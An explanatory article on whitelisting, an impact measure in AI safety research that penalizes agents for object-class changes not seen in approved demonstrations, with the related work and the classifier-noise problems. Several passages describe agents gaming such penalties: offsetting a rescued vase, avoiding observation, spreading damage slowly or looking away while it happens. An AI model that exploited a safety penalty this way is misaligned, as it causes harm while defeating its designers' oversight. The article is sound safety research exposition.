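# Whitelisting: agents that may cause only the kinds of change they have seen allowed

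## Side effects, and the idea of allowing only known changes

Side effects are changes an AI agent causes that its task did not require. Whitelisting is a method for preventing harmful ones. The agent learns a list of permitted changes, such as a dirty plate becoming a clean plate, from recordings of acceptable behaviour. It then loses reward whenever it causes a change that is not on the list. Alex Turner proposed the method in *Worrying about the Vase*, published online in June 2018 under the name TurnTrout.

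*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water on the most direct route. The robot is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designers' formula assigns to what the robot does. If the formula gives reward only for moving the box, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase, and going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over.

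The robot's learning worked here, but its reward formula is at fault because it leaves out the vase. Leaving something out of a reward has the same effect as giving it a value of zero. An agent that maximizes such a reward may cause a great deal of disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase doesn't stop it from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and a designer who adds penalties for those will have missed something else. Products already on sale have the same problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. That second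 hazard came to light only after the machines had gone into use in Asia. Customers use a product in many settings beyond the one where its designers tested it, and people differ in what they mind, so even a very careful list of penalties made at the factory will have gaps.

There is some reason to hope for a general remedy. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects are similar across very different tasks; a painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. The researchers also expect an unplanned change to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want; the vase, for instance, is probably where somebody put it.

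### Putting a price on change

If unplanned change is usually bad, a designer can charge the agent for change in general and skip the list of harms. An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an agent changes the world, so that the score can count against the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form, which at each time step comes to:

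total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation is some measure of how far the current state of the world is from a baseline state, and β sets how much weight the deviation gets relative to the task.

In an invented example, a detour around the vase loses the robot 1 point of task reward, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, and β is 5. Breaking the vase would save 1 point but incur a penalty of 5, so the robot walks around it. If the same robot can earn 20 points by making an omelette, and must break three eggs at a deviation of 1 each, the penalty is 15 and the omelette is still worth making. A flat prohibition on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would rule out the omelette however large the reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

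The result then depends on how one measures deviation. An obvious measure is the raw distance between states of the world, such as TurnTrout's example of adding up how far every particle has moved.

The distance has to be measured from some baseline, and the simplest is the state of the world when the agent started. An agent scored against that baseline loses reward for every change, whoever made it, so it has a reason to stop other people's changes as well as its own. TurnTrout calls this fault clinginess. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Under a penalty that uses the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone.

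The usual answer is to compare against an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, describes this comparison as the one most existing approaches use. "Doing nothing" may mean that the agent was never switched on, or that it is on and chooses a null action at every step. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is not really passive.

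### Saving a vase costs as much as breaking one

A worse problem with the inaction baseline is that an agent gets the same penalty for breaking a vase that would have stayed whole as for catching one that would have fallen and broken, even though the first act does harm and the second does good. This happens because the penalty measures how far the world is from where it would have been had the agent done nothing, and whole is as far from broken as broken is from whole.

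Besides discouraging rescues, this penalty can lead an agent to undo one. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge, and they reward the agent for taking it off. The vase would have smashed if the agent had done nothing, so as long as the rescued vase stays whole, the world differs from the baseline and the agent keeps incurring the penalty. After collecting the reward, the agent can put the vase back on the belt and let it smash, which makes the world match the baseline again and reduces the penalty to zero.

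This is offsetting, which means undoing a good result or adding a harm so that the total measured change looks small. In TurnTrout's larger example, an agent cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low.

There are two accounts of where the fault lies. TurnTrout blames the symmetry of the distance. Krakovna and colleagues blame the baseline, and they replace it with one that branches off afresh at each step and asks only what would have happened had the agent skipped its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, skipping an action leaves it off the belt, so the penalty falls once and then stops. (The price is extra machinery for delayed effects. An agent that sets a vase on the belt has, at that moment, broken nothing, so the method has to run the world forward to see the crash coming.)

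The accounts are compatible. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the inaction baseline leads to offsetting only when the measure penalizes the agent for taking the vase off the belt. Without a penalty for rescues, the agent would have nothing to offset, at least in this example. A measure that exempts rescues has to distinguish the direction of a change, which raw distance cannot do.

Raw distance has other defects. A measure that counts every particle covers the whole universe, so random events far from Earth can swamp the effects of anything the agent does in the room. It is also hard to compute. And if the agent's every act slightly disturbs almost everything, as in the butterfly effect, then all of its plans may score the same enormous impact, and the penalty would not affect which one it picks.

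### Listing what is allowed

TurnTrout proposed instead to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else." An effect here is a change in an object's class. When a vase breaks, for example, an object passes from the class "vase" to the class "shards", written vase → shards. The whitelist is the set of transitions that the agent may cause without penalty, and it comes from recordings of agents making acceptable changes. A household robot might see plates washed and laundry folded, and those changes would go on its list. Nobody would have shown it a vase being smashed, so vase → shards would carry a penalty even if no designer had thought about vases.

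Like any impact measure, the whitelist supplements the task reward. The size of the penalty depends on how far the agent's beliefs about each object have shifted. Transitions have a direction, so an agent that may turn a dirty plate into a clean one may not necessarily dirty a clean one. Whitelisting also avoids scoring the rescue of a vase the same as breaking it. Lifting the vase off the belt incurs no penalty because no object changes class.

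A commenter on TurnTrout's post compared the idea with computer security, where one can either block programs known to be harmful or allow only programs on an approved list. An approved list also stops new viruses that nobody has identified yet, which the first method would miss.

Whitelisting is safer when the list is incomplete, as it always will be. An agent with a list of forbidden changes may cause any harm the list omits, whereas a gap in a list of permitted changes is, in TurnTrout's view, a missed opportunity, because the robot declines to do something useful and somebody can extend the list. This advantage holds only for harms that show up as a change from one object class to another, since the agent can't penalize damage it has no class for.

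The post lists offsetting among the problems that whitelisting avoids, but this is less certain than it sounds. It seems right for the vase on the belt, but a commenter doubted that it holds in general. Curing cancer has long-run consequences, such as longer lives, and the commenter argued that the agent would still have something to cancel out unless the whitelist covered all the important ones. Another commenter imagined an agent that cures a fatal disease and then kills the patient, because a living patient would go on to cause changes that are not on the list. TurnTrout replied that the real problem here is clinginess, since an agent that did not count other people's later changes against itself would have no reason to kill anyone. He also accepted that whitelisting as it stood was clingy, and that the agent might well cure people and then put them in stasis. The claim that whitelisting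 avoids offsetting therefore depends on solving clinginess, which the post leaves open.

### Where the proposal came from

The post went up on 16 June 2018 with a paper and a repository of Python code. It opens by quoting the passage about the box and the vase. Krakovna and colleagues released the first version of their paper the same month, and TurnTrout's post cites their work on the vase and the belt. A commenter pointed to a paper from Satinder Singh's laboratory that also uses a whitelist. That list names the features of the world that an agent may alter, and the agent can ask a human about a small number of features outside it. TurnTrout objected that somebody would have to write out all the features beforehand, and asked how such an agent would treat a door that is ajar. His own version was meant to need only an agent that can divide its surroundings into objects and hold beliefs about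 what each one is.

Earlier work also sought cautious, low-impact agents. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked for a penalty that would stop a house-building AI from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials but still let it improve the life of the family moving in. They warned that a simple impact penalty might lead it to build the house and keep the owner out. On the *low impact* page of the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a blacklist of dangerous things to leave alone would fail once an AI gained the power to affect something new. He also considers whitelisting a few welcome consequences of a task, such as cured patients noticing that they feel better, and minimizing all others. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* applies similar caution to learning. An AI that has seen five burritos should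 make a sixth much like them, with ingredients from the store, because a more unusual burrito might be poisonous in a way that no training example ruled out.

TurnTrout described an impact measure as an extra precaution added to an agent's goals, not a replacement for them. He was fairly confident that whitelisting would help make near-term systems safer, but sceptical that it would hold up in very capable ones. He granted that even an ideal version could not make a badly directed agent safe. He thought the same was true of an off-switch, but people don't treat that limit as a reason to omit one.

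One commenter asked whether the method would have any lasting use. Some orders, such as "make money" or "win this war", cannot be carried out without large side effects, and an agent can tell the good ones from the bad only if it has a detailed model of what its user values. An agent with such a model would avoid breaking vases anyway. TurnTrout answered that this argument assumes the agent's goals are already right, and that its builders may be unable to tell whether they are. An impact measure is meant for that case, because it limits the damage a mistaken goal can do. This is useful for a robot carrying a box across a room, but much less so for winning a war, where the order calls for large effects.

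## How a change is represented and penalized

In TurnTrout's method, the agent detects changes by tracking its own beliefs. It divides what it sees into objects, estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class, and compares those probabilities before and after it acts. If probability has moved from one class to another and that pair of classes isn't on the whitelist, the agent loses reward in proportion to the amount that moved.

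### Objects, classes and beliefs

A robot in a kitchen might divide the scene into a plate, a vase, a table and a cat. For each object it has a belief distribution, which gives the probability that the object belongs to each possible class. In TurnTrout's example, an object is a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with probability 0.3 and a computer with probability 0.2. The penalty depends only on these probabilities.

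Representing changes object by object keeps the whitelist short. Ten objects that can each belong to any of five classes have almost ten million possible arrangements, too many for anyone to mark every acceptable change from one to another. But five classes give only 20 ordered pairs of different classes, and the whitelist is a selection from those 20. TurnTrout likens this to a Bayesian network, which replaces one large table of joint probabilities with several small ones.

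The whitelist contains permitted changes, not objects the agent may touch. One commenter on the post proposed sorting objects instead. The agent would leave some alone, handle others only in ways that kept them working, and do as it liked with the rest. It could pick up a book, for instance, but couldn't leave it illegible or out of reach. The commenter conceded that this would require writing or learning a definition of "working" for nearly every function an object can have. TurnTrout thought this would turn a simple safeguard into a much harder learning problem.

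The agent can fill the list from videos by tracking changes in them as it does in its own surroundings. If an object looks like a dirty plate at the start of a clip and a clean plate at the end, the agent adds dirty plate → clean plate to the list. Because the list stores classes of objects, one clip covers every plate, which is why TurnTrout hoped that a small training set would be enough. A designer can also use the list to shape behaviour. For example, TurnTrout imagines an agent that plays the arcade game Space Invaders and destroys only ships of certain colours.

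When the agent acts, it compares what it believes about an object at one time step with what it believes at the next. If it believes the object is a vase at time t and a heap of shards at t+1, it receives a penalty for the difference, even if it expected the vase to break. TurnTrout explained this in reply to a commenter who worried that the agent would be penalized only for changes it had not expected, and so could knock over the vase without penalty if it was sure beforehand that it would.

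The same commenter pointed out that a penalty on changed beliefs gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Suppose the robot sees a shape in a dark corner that is equally likely to be a vase or a box. It steps closer and becomes 95 percent sure it is a box. The object hasn't changed, but 0.45 of probability has moved from vase to box, so the robot is penalized for looking unless vase-to-box is on the whitelist. TurnTrout had also noticed this and saw it as part of the more general problem of getting agents to want accurate beliefs at all. He thought combining the penalty with the task reward would help. It probably would where the robot has to see well to do its job, but the robot would still have a reason to avoid looking at anything else.

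### The price of a broken vase

TurnTrout's post describes the penalty in words, as proportional to how much probability changes hands among the classes. One formula that fits the description is:

penalty = λ × Σ m(a → b)

Here m(a → b) is the amount of probability that moved from class a to class b for one object. The sum runs over all objects and, for each object, all pairs of classes that are not on the whitelist. The designer chooses the weight λ, which plays the same role as β in the general formula of Krakovna and colleagues.

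In a comment under the post, TurnTrout gives the reward that the agent actually learns from:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty(s, s′)

R is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The penalty depends on the whitelist and the two states, but not on the action, so in this basic form it can't distinguish a vase the robot broke from one the cat knocked over in the same second.

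Suppose an object might be a vase, shards or a box. Before the robot moves, its beliefs about the object are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in that order, and afterwards they are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The probability of a vase has fallen by 0.7, that of shards has risen by 0.7 and that of a box is unchanged. So m(vase → shards) is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.7λ.

Suppose that going straight through the vase saves the robot two steps, and that it loses 1 point per step. Breaking the vase then gains it 2 points but brings a penalty of 0.7λ, so the robot goes around the vase only when λ is greater than 2/0.7, or about 2.9. At λ = 2 the penalty is 1.4 and the robot breaks the vase, while at λ = 5 the penalty is 3.5 and it goes around.

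If the robot had been certain at both times, all the probability would have moved and any λ above 2 would have been enough. The penalty for smashing the same vase is smaller when the robot is unsure what it is looking at, so a designer who sets λ must allow for the classifier's mistakes.

Penalties for separate objects add up, so a second broken vase adds another 0.7λ. Krakovna and colleagues criticize an impact measure without this property, in which the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the starting state. One broken vase already makes that impossible, so the penalty is the same if the agent breaks a hundred.

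If the robot is certain of what it sees, the formula gives the same penalty, λ, to every transition that isn't whitelisted, whether a vase becomes shards or a living cat becomes a dead one. A λ high enough to protect the cat will also make the robot take very long detours to protect a mug. The designer could give each transition its own weight, but would then have to think of the harms one at a time and guess a weight for each, which whitelisting was supposed to make unnecessary.

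The penalty also applies when the change would increase the task reward. TurnTrout describes an agent that has a can of blue spray paint and must find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal. An ordinary agent may learn to paint the red tiles blue. If the whitelist lacks red tile → blue tile, the agent is penalized for each tile it paints, so it will look for a path of tiles that are already blue unless a painted path is shorter by enough to outweigh the penalties.

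### When two classes lose and two gain

In the vase example, only one class lost probability and only one gained it, so the probability could only have moved from the first to the second. Often more classes are involved. Suppose the robot is scrubbing an object in murky water, and the object is equally likely to be a dirty plate or a vase. When the robot has finished, the object is equally likely to be a clean plate or a heap of shards. Two classes have lost 0.5 each and two have gained 0.5 each. The only relevant entry on the whitelist is dirty plate → clean plate.

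| How the probability moved | Dirty plate → clean plate | Vase → shards | Dirty plate → shards | Vase → clean plate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plate came clean or a vase broke | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5λ |
| A plate broke or a vase became a plate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | λ |
| An even mixture of the two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75λ |

All three rows are consistent with the robot's beliefs before and after, and so is every mixture of them. The phrase "changed hands" doesn't specify which one to use, so the penalty needs a further rule for choosing among them.

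One candidate is to apply the lowest penalty that the beliefs allow, which here is 0.5λ. This is an optimal transport problem, in which each route has a weight and the aim is to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total weight. Listed transitions have weight 0 and all others have weight 1. The rule gives a sensible answer for the plate, but it resolves every uncertainty in the agent's favor, which is odd for a safety measure. Applying the highest penalty would be cautious, but it would penalize the robot as if it had turned a vase into a plate.

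A designer could also split each class's loss among the gaining classes in proportion to their gains. This is easy to compute and doesn't depend on what is on the whitelist. It produces the last row of the table, which again assigns a quarter of the probability to a change from vase to plate.

A better rule would have the robot keep joint beliefs about what the object was before and what it is now. Then m(a → b) is the probability that the object was an a and has become a b. A robot that knows that scrubbing cleans plates and sometimes breaks vases would arrive at the first row for the right reason. The rule would also handle the shape in the dark corner. When the robot steps closer and sees a box, it concludes that the object was probably a box all along, so it assigns little probability to a change. The drawback is that the robot needs a model of how objects tend to change, and part of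 whitelisting's appeal is that it requires so little modeling of that kind.

### Direction and chains

Each transition has a direction, so a recording of somebody gluing a vase back together whitelists shards → vase but not vase → shards. The robot can then move 0.7 of probability from shards to vase without penalty, but moving the same amount from vase to shards is still penalized by 0.7λ.

Because changes have a direction, reversing one also doesn't cancel its penalty. A robot that breaks a vase and then mends it is still penalized for the break, whereas a measure that compared only the final scene with a baseline might find no difference. This seems right for vases but is less convenient for doors. A robot that opens a door, passes through and shuts it needs both closed door → open door and open door → closed door on its list, even though it leaves the house as it found it.

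The transitive closure of a whitelist is the list enlarged to allow a → c whenever it allows a → b and b → c. TurnTrout's post claims that the whitelist is already "provably closed under transitivity", presumably because an agent that may turn a into b, and b into c, can get from a to c without a penalty.

A commenter objected that this holds only if the agent can make both changes and doesn't mind the effort they take. Suppose the list has log → planks and planks → bench but not log → bench. A robot with a saw can make a bench without penalty, but a robot with only a chisel would be penalized for carving one straight from the log. With λ at 5 and no doubt about the classes, that penalty is 5 points. Now suppose a robot can do either, and loses 1 point for each extra step. If sawing planks first adds three steps, it will saw planks it doesn't need, but if sawing adds eight, it will carve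 the bench and accept the penalty. Neither makes much sense when the owner is happy with logs becoming planks and planks becoming benches.

TurnTrout agreed that the agent could need extra time or resources if a → c were missing from the whitelist. He said he had been thinking about what people ought to prefer, and that somebody who accepts a → b and b → c should not object to a → c happening over time. The commenter suggested using the transitive closure of the list instead. This is easy to compute because the classes and permitted transitions form a directed graph, with classes as dots and transitions as arrows. The computer only has to add an arrow from each class to every class it can already reach by following arrows. TurnTrout liked the suggestion but noted that it gets harder in a latent space, where objects are points and there is no fixed set of classes to connect.

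Taking the closure also makes the penalty depend less on how often the agent observes its surroundings. A robot that checks every minute sees a log become planks and the planks become a bench, and it incurs no penalty. If it checked once an hour, it would see a log become a bench, and without the closure it would incur a penalty of λ for the same work. However, the closure also approves in advance the overall change produced by any chain of allowed changes, and TurnTrout's principle about preferences can fail when a series of harmless steps ends in something harmful.

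### A list of features instead

The whitelist from Satinder Singh's laboratory covers features of the world instead of transitions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, was published in the same year as TurnTrout's post. It describes each state by the values of a fixed set of features, such as the robot's location, whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean and where each box stands. The agent may change free features in any way and must never change locked ones. It treats the remaining features, called unknown, as locked until it hears what the user wants.

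In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Two others go through an open door, push one of two boxes out of the way and open a second door. The slowest of the four goes around all the boxes but still has to open the second door. The robot knows that it may move itself and flip the switch, but it doesn't know whether it may make any of the other changes.

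Zhang and colleagues find the robot's plan with a linear program, which maximizes a total subject to linear conditions. For every state and action, the program has a variable for how often the robot should expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. It maximizes total reward while requiring these variables to be zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. This is a hard constraint, so the robot will not dirty the carpet however long the detour. If any safe plan exists, the program finds the best one.

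In the switch example no safe plan exists at first, because every route needs either the carpet or the second door, so the robot has to ask. Zhang and colleagues assume that it may interrupt the user once, with a question about a limited number of features, and they give a method for choosing those features. The robot first discards features that no best plan would ever touch, such as a third box and a third door in this example. For each possible question about the remaining features, it then works out how much worse off it would be in the case where another question would have helped the most. It asks the question for which this worst-case loss is smallest. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets scattered over a six-by-six grid, the method chose questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it ran much faster as the questions grew longer. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy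 Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, later proposed a different aim for a robot that has no safe plan yet. They look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that there isn't one.

### What the soft penalty gains and gives up

TurnTrout claimed that whitelisting has many advantages over the feature list. His first objection to the list was that somebody has to write it out. He added that if a user must name all the effects anyway, marking each one as good or bad at most doubles the work, so there is little point in sparing the user that step.

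This is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, because the features in their set-up belong to the agent's model, which a designer could write once, while the permissions differ from one user to the next. TurnTrout's agent also needs a vocabulary, since it can recognize only the classes that its classifier covers. Krakovna and colleagues wanted, among other things, to avoid defining disruptions by state features chosen beforehand. Whitelisting only partly avoids this, since it replaces a list of features with a list of classes. The classes are probably easier to obtain, because a classifier can learn them from pictures and use them in a room that no designer has seen.

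A feature list can also express conditions that a list of transitions cannot. A user might allow interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors are shut, or allow the robot to move a box only a short distance. Zhang and colleagues mention both cases, though their main method leaves them out. In an extension, they also consider doors that the robot may open if it closes them by the end. TurnTrout's list can't express any of these conditions because it deals with one object and one pair of classes at a time.

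TurnTrout also claimed that his approach works where events are partly random, and said it wasn't clear to him how to extend theirs to such cases. The linear program already includes probabilities, and the switch example is deterministic only for simplicity. But the program forbids any visit to a state in which a locked feature has changed, so if every route has even a one-in-a-million chance of marking the carpet, no plan is allowed. The whitelist agent would multiply the penalty by one in a million and proceed.

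TurnTrout's penalty also has the advantage that many ordinary learning algorithms can use it without a complete model of the world, because it turns one reward function into another. He expected it to add little computing time. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions, and they say that their program can become unmanageable in large problems. TurnTrout granted that an agent does need a reasonably accurate model to compare its effects with what would have happened anyway.

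The remaining advantages all come from the soft penalty. TurnTrout's agent can accept an unknown effect in return for a large enough reward, and it can act when no perfect plan exists. He wrote that the other agent would do "literally anything" to prevent an unknown effect. With λ at 5, a whitelist agent that is sure of what it sees will dirty a carpet, even if that change is not on its whitelist, when a detour would lose it more than 5 points.

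A whitelisting agent can't guarantee that it will obey its list, because it weighs penalties against rewards. If the penalty for breaking a vase is 3.5 points, the agent will break one whenever doing so gains it 4. TurnTrout acknowledged that the agent of Zhang and colleagues has such a guarantee and called it "nice". Their guarantee covers only what the model contains, so a vase that is not among the features has no protection, but within those limits the agent won't commit a violation for any reward, however large.

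The designer of a soft penalty can raise λ, but any fixed value is a guess about how much reward the agent could gain by breaking the rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem for attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's later impact measure, which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The method adjusts λ while the agent is running and formally guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. It also works with scoring functions other than AUP's, perhaps including a whitelist penalty. That would still be weaker than a hard constraint, because the guarantee allows some violations.

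## The experiment, and the dependence on the object classifier

The penalty protects a vase only if the agent detects that the vase has changed, however large λ is. That depends on the object classifier, the program that supplies the agent's beliefs about each object. When TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 2018, he simulated the classifier's output, which let him choose how unreliable it was.

### One hundred small rooms

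TurnTrout generated 100 random gridworlds (simulated rooms divided into squares), none larger than five squares by five. The task reward depended only on reaching a goal square quickly, with no penalty for breaking objects.

He compared a plain Q-learning agent with one that also had a whitelist penalty. A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, and corrects the estimates with experience.

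The simulation drew the probability that the agent gave to each object's true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8, truncated to lie between 0 and 1. The standard deviation, which sets how widely the readings vary, ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At 0, the agent always gave a vase an 80 percent probability of being a vase. At 0.175, four or five readings in a hundred put the true class below 50 percent. If the agent had taken a new reading at every step, the probability for an untouched vase would have changed by 0.15 to 0.2 on average between steps at this setting. The agent used a Bayesian method to distinguish this noise from real changes.

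The plain agent reached the goal in all 100 rooms but broke more than 80 objects along the way, while the whitelist agent broke almost none. At what TurnTrout calls reasonable levels of noise, the whitelist agent finished every room with no side effects. As the noise increased, it failed more rooms, up to about 10 of the 100.

The noise mostly led to unfinished tasks, and hardly any extra vases broke, probably because the agent detected changes that hadn't happened and overestimated the penalty for some routes. Leaving tasks unfinished is a better way for a safety measure to fail than breaking vases, but this result may be partly due to the kind of noise in the simulation. The readings scattered around the right answer, so an agent that combined several of them would usually get it right. A real classifier may mistake a cracked vase for a whole one every time, and looking again won't correct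 that error.

The rooms were also very easy to learn, because a Q-learning agent can visit each of 25 squares many times, which is impossible in a house. The agent was given the object classes too. In a comment, TurnTrout said he had relaxed the problem by assuming a "friendly ontology", meaning that the agent's division of the world into objects and classes already suited the task. A designer who knew that the rooms contained vases could have hand-written a penalty for breaking them. Whitelisting is supposed to cover harms that nobody thought of, and testing that would require objects the designer had not planned for.

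The experiment does support the narrower claim that, when an agent's beliefs are roughly right, adding the whitelist penalty to an ordinary reward is enough to make an ordinary learner go around the vases, even with moderate random noise.

The result describes how the agents behaved after learning. A Q-learning agent has to break some vases to learn that breaking them is penalized, which doesn't matter in a simulation but would in a real kitchen. TurnTrout did not claim to make the learning itself safe. He expected an agent with some foresight to learn to avoid actions likely to cause forbidden changes, and suggested training a neural network to predict those changes along with the value of each action.

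### Changes that did not happen

A classifier can report a change that did not occur (called a false change here) or fail to report one that did (a missed change). A false change penalizes the agent for something harmless, while a missed change lets it do damage without a penalty.

False changes add up quickly. Suppose a kitchen contains 50 objects and the robot works for 200 steps. At each step the classifier gives each object the wrong label 1 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. An object seems to change class when one of two successive labels is right and the other is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198. With 50 objects and 200 steps there are 10,000 such comparisons, so the agent sees about 198 class changes in an episode in which nothing changed. (Two different wrong labels in a row would add one more at most.)

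That is almost one false change per step. A few might happen to be on the whitelist, but most would each add a penalty of about λ.

These false penalties can even lead the robot to break things. Take again the robot that saves two steps by going straight through a vase, at 1 point per step, and suppose its episode ends when it reaches the goal. It loses λ points if it breaks the vase, but going around takes two more steps in the kitchen, which lose it 2 points plus about 1.98λ in false penalties. Breaking the vase loses fewer points whatever value λ has, because raising λ also raises the false penalties for the extra steps.

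This problem goes away if the robot works for a fixed time, since the false penalties are then about the same on either route. But the real penalty is still mixed in with hundreds of false ones, so the robot needs far more experience to learn which of its actions caused damage. The robot also has a reason to keep few objects in view, because an object it can't see produces no false changes.

### Changes that go unnoticed

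If the robot breaks the vase and the classifier still labels it a vase, the penalty is zero. If the classifier misses a fraction q of breaks at random, the expected penalty for a break is (1 − q)λ. With λ at 5 and 2 points to gain from breaking the vase, a classifier that misses half of all breaks gives an expected penalty of 2.5, so the robot goes around. If the classifier misses 70 percent, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the robot breaks the vase. The designer can correct this by doubling λ, but that also doubles the penalty for every change the classifier reports by mistake.

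Raising λ does not deter damage that the classifier misses, because the penalty for that damage is zero whatever the value of λ. An agent that learns by trial and error will tend to find such cases, because training reinforces shortcuts that go unpenalized.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measured both kinds of error in a gridworld with learned perception. They trained an agent to fetch a key and open a door. The agent had a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. They then altered the world and tested whether various detectors picked up the change. Their main detector raises an alarm when the observations differ too much from the model's predictions.

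In one test, the door was replaced with empty space. The main detector's alarms were correct 97 percent of the time, but it raised an alarm in only 14 percent of the steps where it should have. An older detector caught 70 percent of those steps, but about a third of its alarms were false.

The 14 percent is less damaging than it looks, because the main detector's first alarm came within one step on average and a whitelist has to penalize a change only once. But these detectors have an easier task than a whitelist agent's classifier, since they only flag that something is unusual and don't have to identify which object became what.

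### Discounting noise, and slow damage

TurnTrout dealt with false changes by reducing the penalty for each shift in belief according to how likely it was that noise had caused it. A simple formula for this is:

penalty for a shift = λ × m × (1 − n)

Here m is, as before, the amount of probability that moved between two classes, and n is the probability that the shift was only noise.

In the kitchen, the agent can estimate n by looking again. A single "shards" label might well be an error. If errors are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only about once in a million times, so the agent can be fairly sure that the vase is broken. If it learns to give isolated flickers an n of 0.99, the 198 false changes add up to a penalty of only about 2λ. The two extra steps around the vase then add 0.02λ, and the robot goes around it again. A real classifier's errors are seldom independent,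 though. A reflection that makes a vase look like shards in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

The discount also hides damage that happens slowly. Suppose the robot leaves a houseplant beside a hot oven, and over 20 steps the agent's belief moves by 0.7 from "living plant" to "dead plant". That is 0.035 per step, well within the ordinary wobble. If the agent gives each of these shifts an n of 0.98 and λ is 5, the total penalty is 0.07. A sudden change of the same size would bring a penalty of almost 3.5. TurnTrout pointed out that an agent could exploit this by spreading its forbidden effects over a long time.

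Whether a change counts as slow also depends on how often the agent looks. If a robot looks once a second, a vase that takes half a second to fall apart is whole in one frame and broken in the next. At 100 frames a second, the same break is spread over 50 frames, with a shift of 0.014 in each. A designer who fits a faster camera would therefore unintentionally weaken the penalty, unless the noise estimate changes too.

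One remedy is to compare the agent's present belief with an older one. Over 20 steps the plant's shift is 0.7 again, and averaging many readings makes it easy to see because random wobbles partly cancel. But any fixed interval can miss an even slower change, and a long one delays the penalty until the agent can hardly connect it with the action that caused it. Another remedy is a running-sum test, a statistical method that adds up small deviations until they pass a threshold. The older detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested uses one, and it raised many false alarms at its recommended threshold.

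TurnTrout answered that the problem disappears if the agent's beliefs contain no noise to discount, and he presumed this would be true of an advanced agent. Without the discount, 20 shifts of 0.035 add up to 0.7, so the robot loses 0.7λ for the plant, just as it would for a sudden change.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer applies to very capable agents. TurnTrout had more hope for near-term systems, whose beliefs are noisy. Even accurate beliefs change as an agent learns more, as with the shape in the dark corner, so the agent would still need something like joint beliefs to avoid a penalty for looking.

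TurnTrout was also unsure whether the designer of a more advanced agent would still have to build in a way of dividing the world into objects, and which part of a self-modifying agent should supply the penalty's information.

### Out of sight

On camera, an object that leaves the frame looks the same as one that ceases to exist. TurnTrout listed this as an open problem under the heading of object permanence, psychologists' term for knowing that things still exist when nobody is looking at them.

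An agent without object permanence could treat every disappearance as destruction, and it would then be penalized whenever it turned its head. If it instead assumed that missing objects had only left the frame, it could put the vase in an incinerator without penalty.

Damage can also happen while the agent isn't watching. In TurnTrout's example, an agent starts something harmful, looks away and turns back when it is over. A vase has become a heap of shards, but if the agent takes the shards for a new object, it records no change from one class to another. It therefore has a reason to look away while the damage happens.

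The agent could avoid this by keeping a belief about each object after it goes out of view and using predictions to update that belief. A robot that leaves food on a lit stove and walks out should become steadily more confident that the food is burning, and incur the penalty as its confidence grows. If its beliefs about unseen things stay frozen, it incurs the penalty only if it comes back to look, so it can avoid the penalty by staying away.

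To predict what happens to objects while it is away, the agent needs a model of how they behave. Without one, it has to recognize when it returns that the shards came from the vase, even though it has not been watching the vase and the shards look different.

### What recent vision systems can do

In 2018 TurnTrout thought existing segmentation and tracking methods would provide most of the perception a whitelist agent needs. Segmentation identifies which parts of an image belong to which object, and tracking follows each object from frame to frame. Both have improved a great deal since then.

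Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a system from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything matching it in an image or a short video, tracking each match through the video. They trained it on four million different phrases, so a designer is no longer limited to a small fixed set of classes. The system still needs to be given the phrases, but a language model can supply them.

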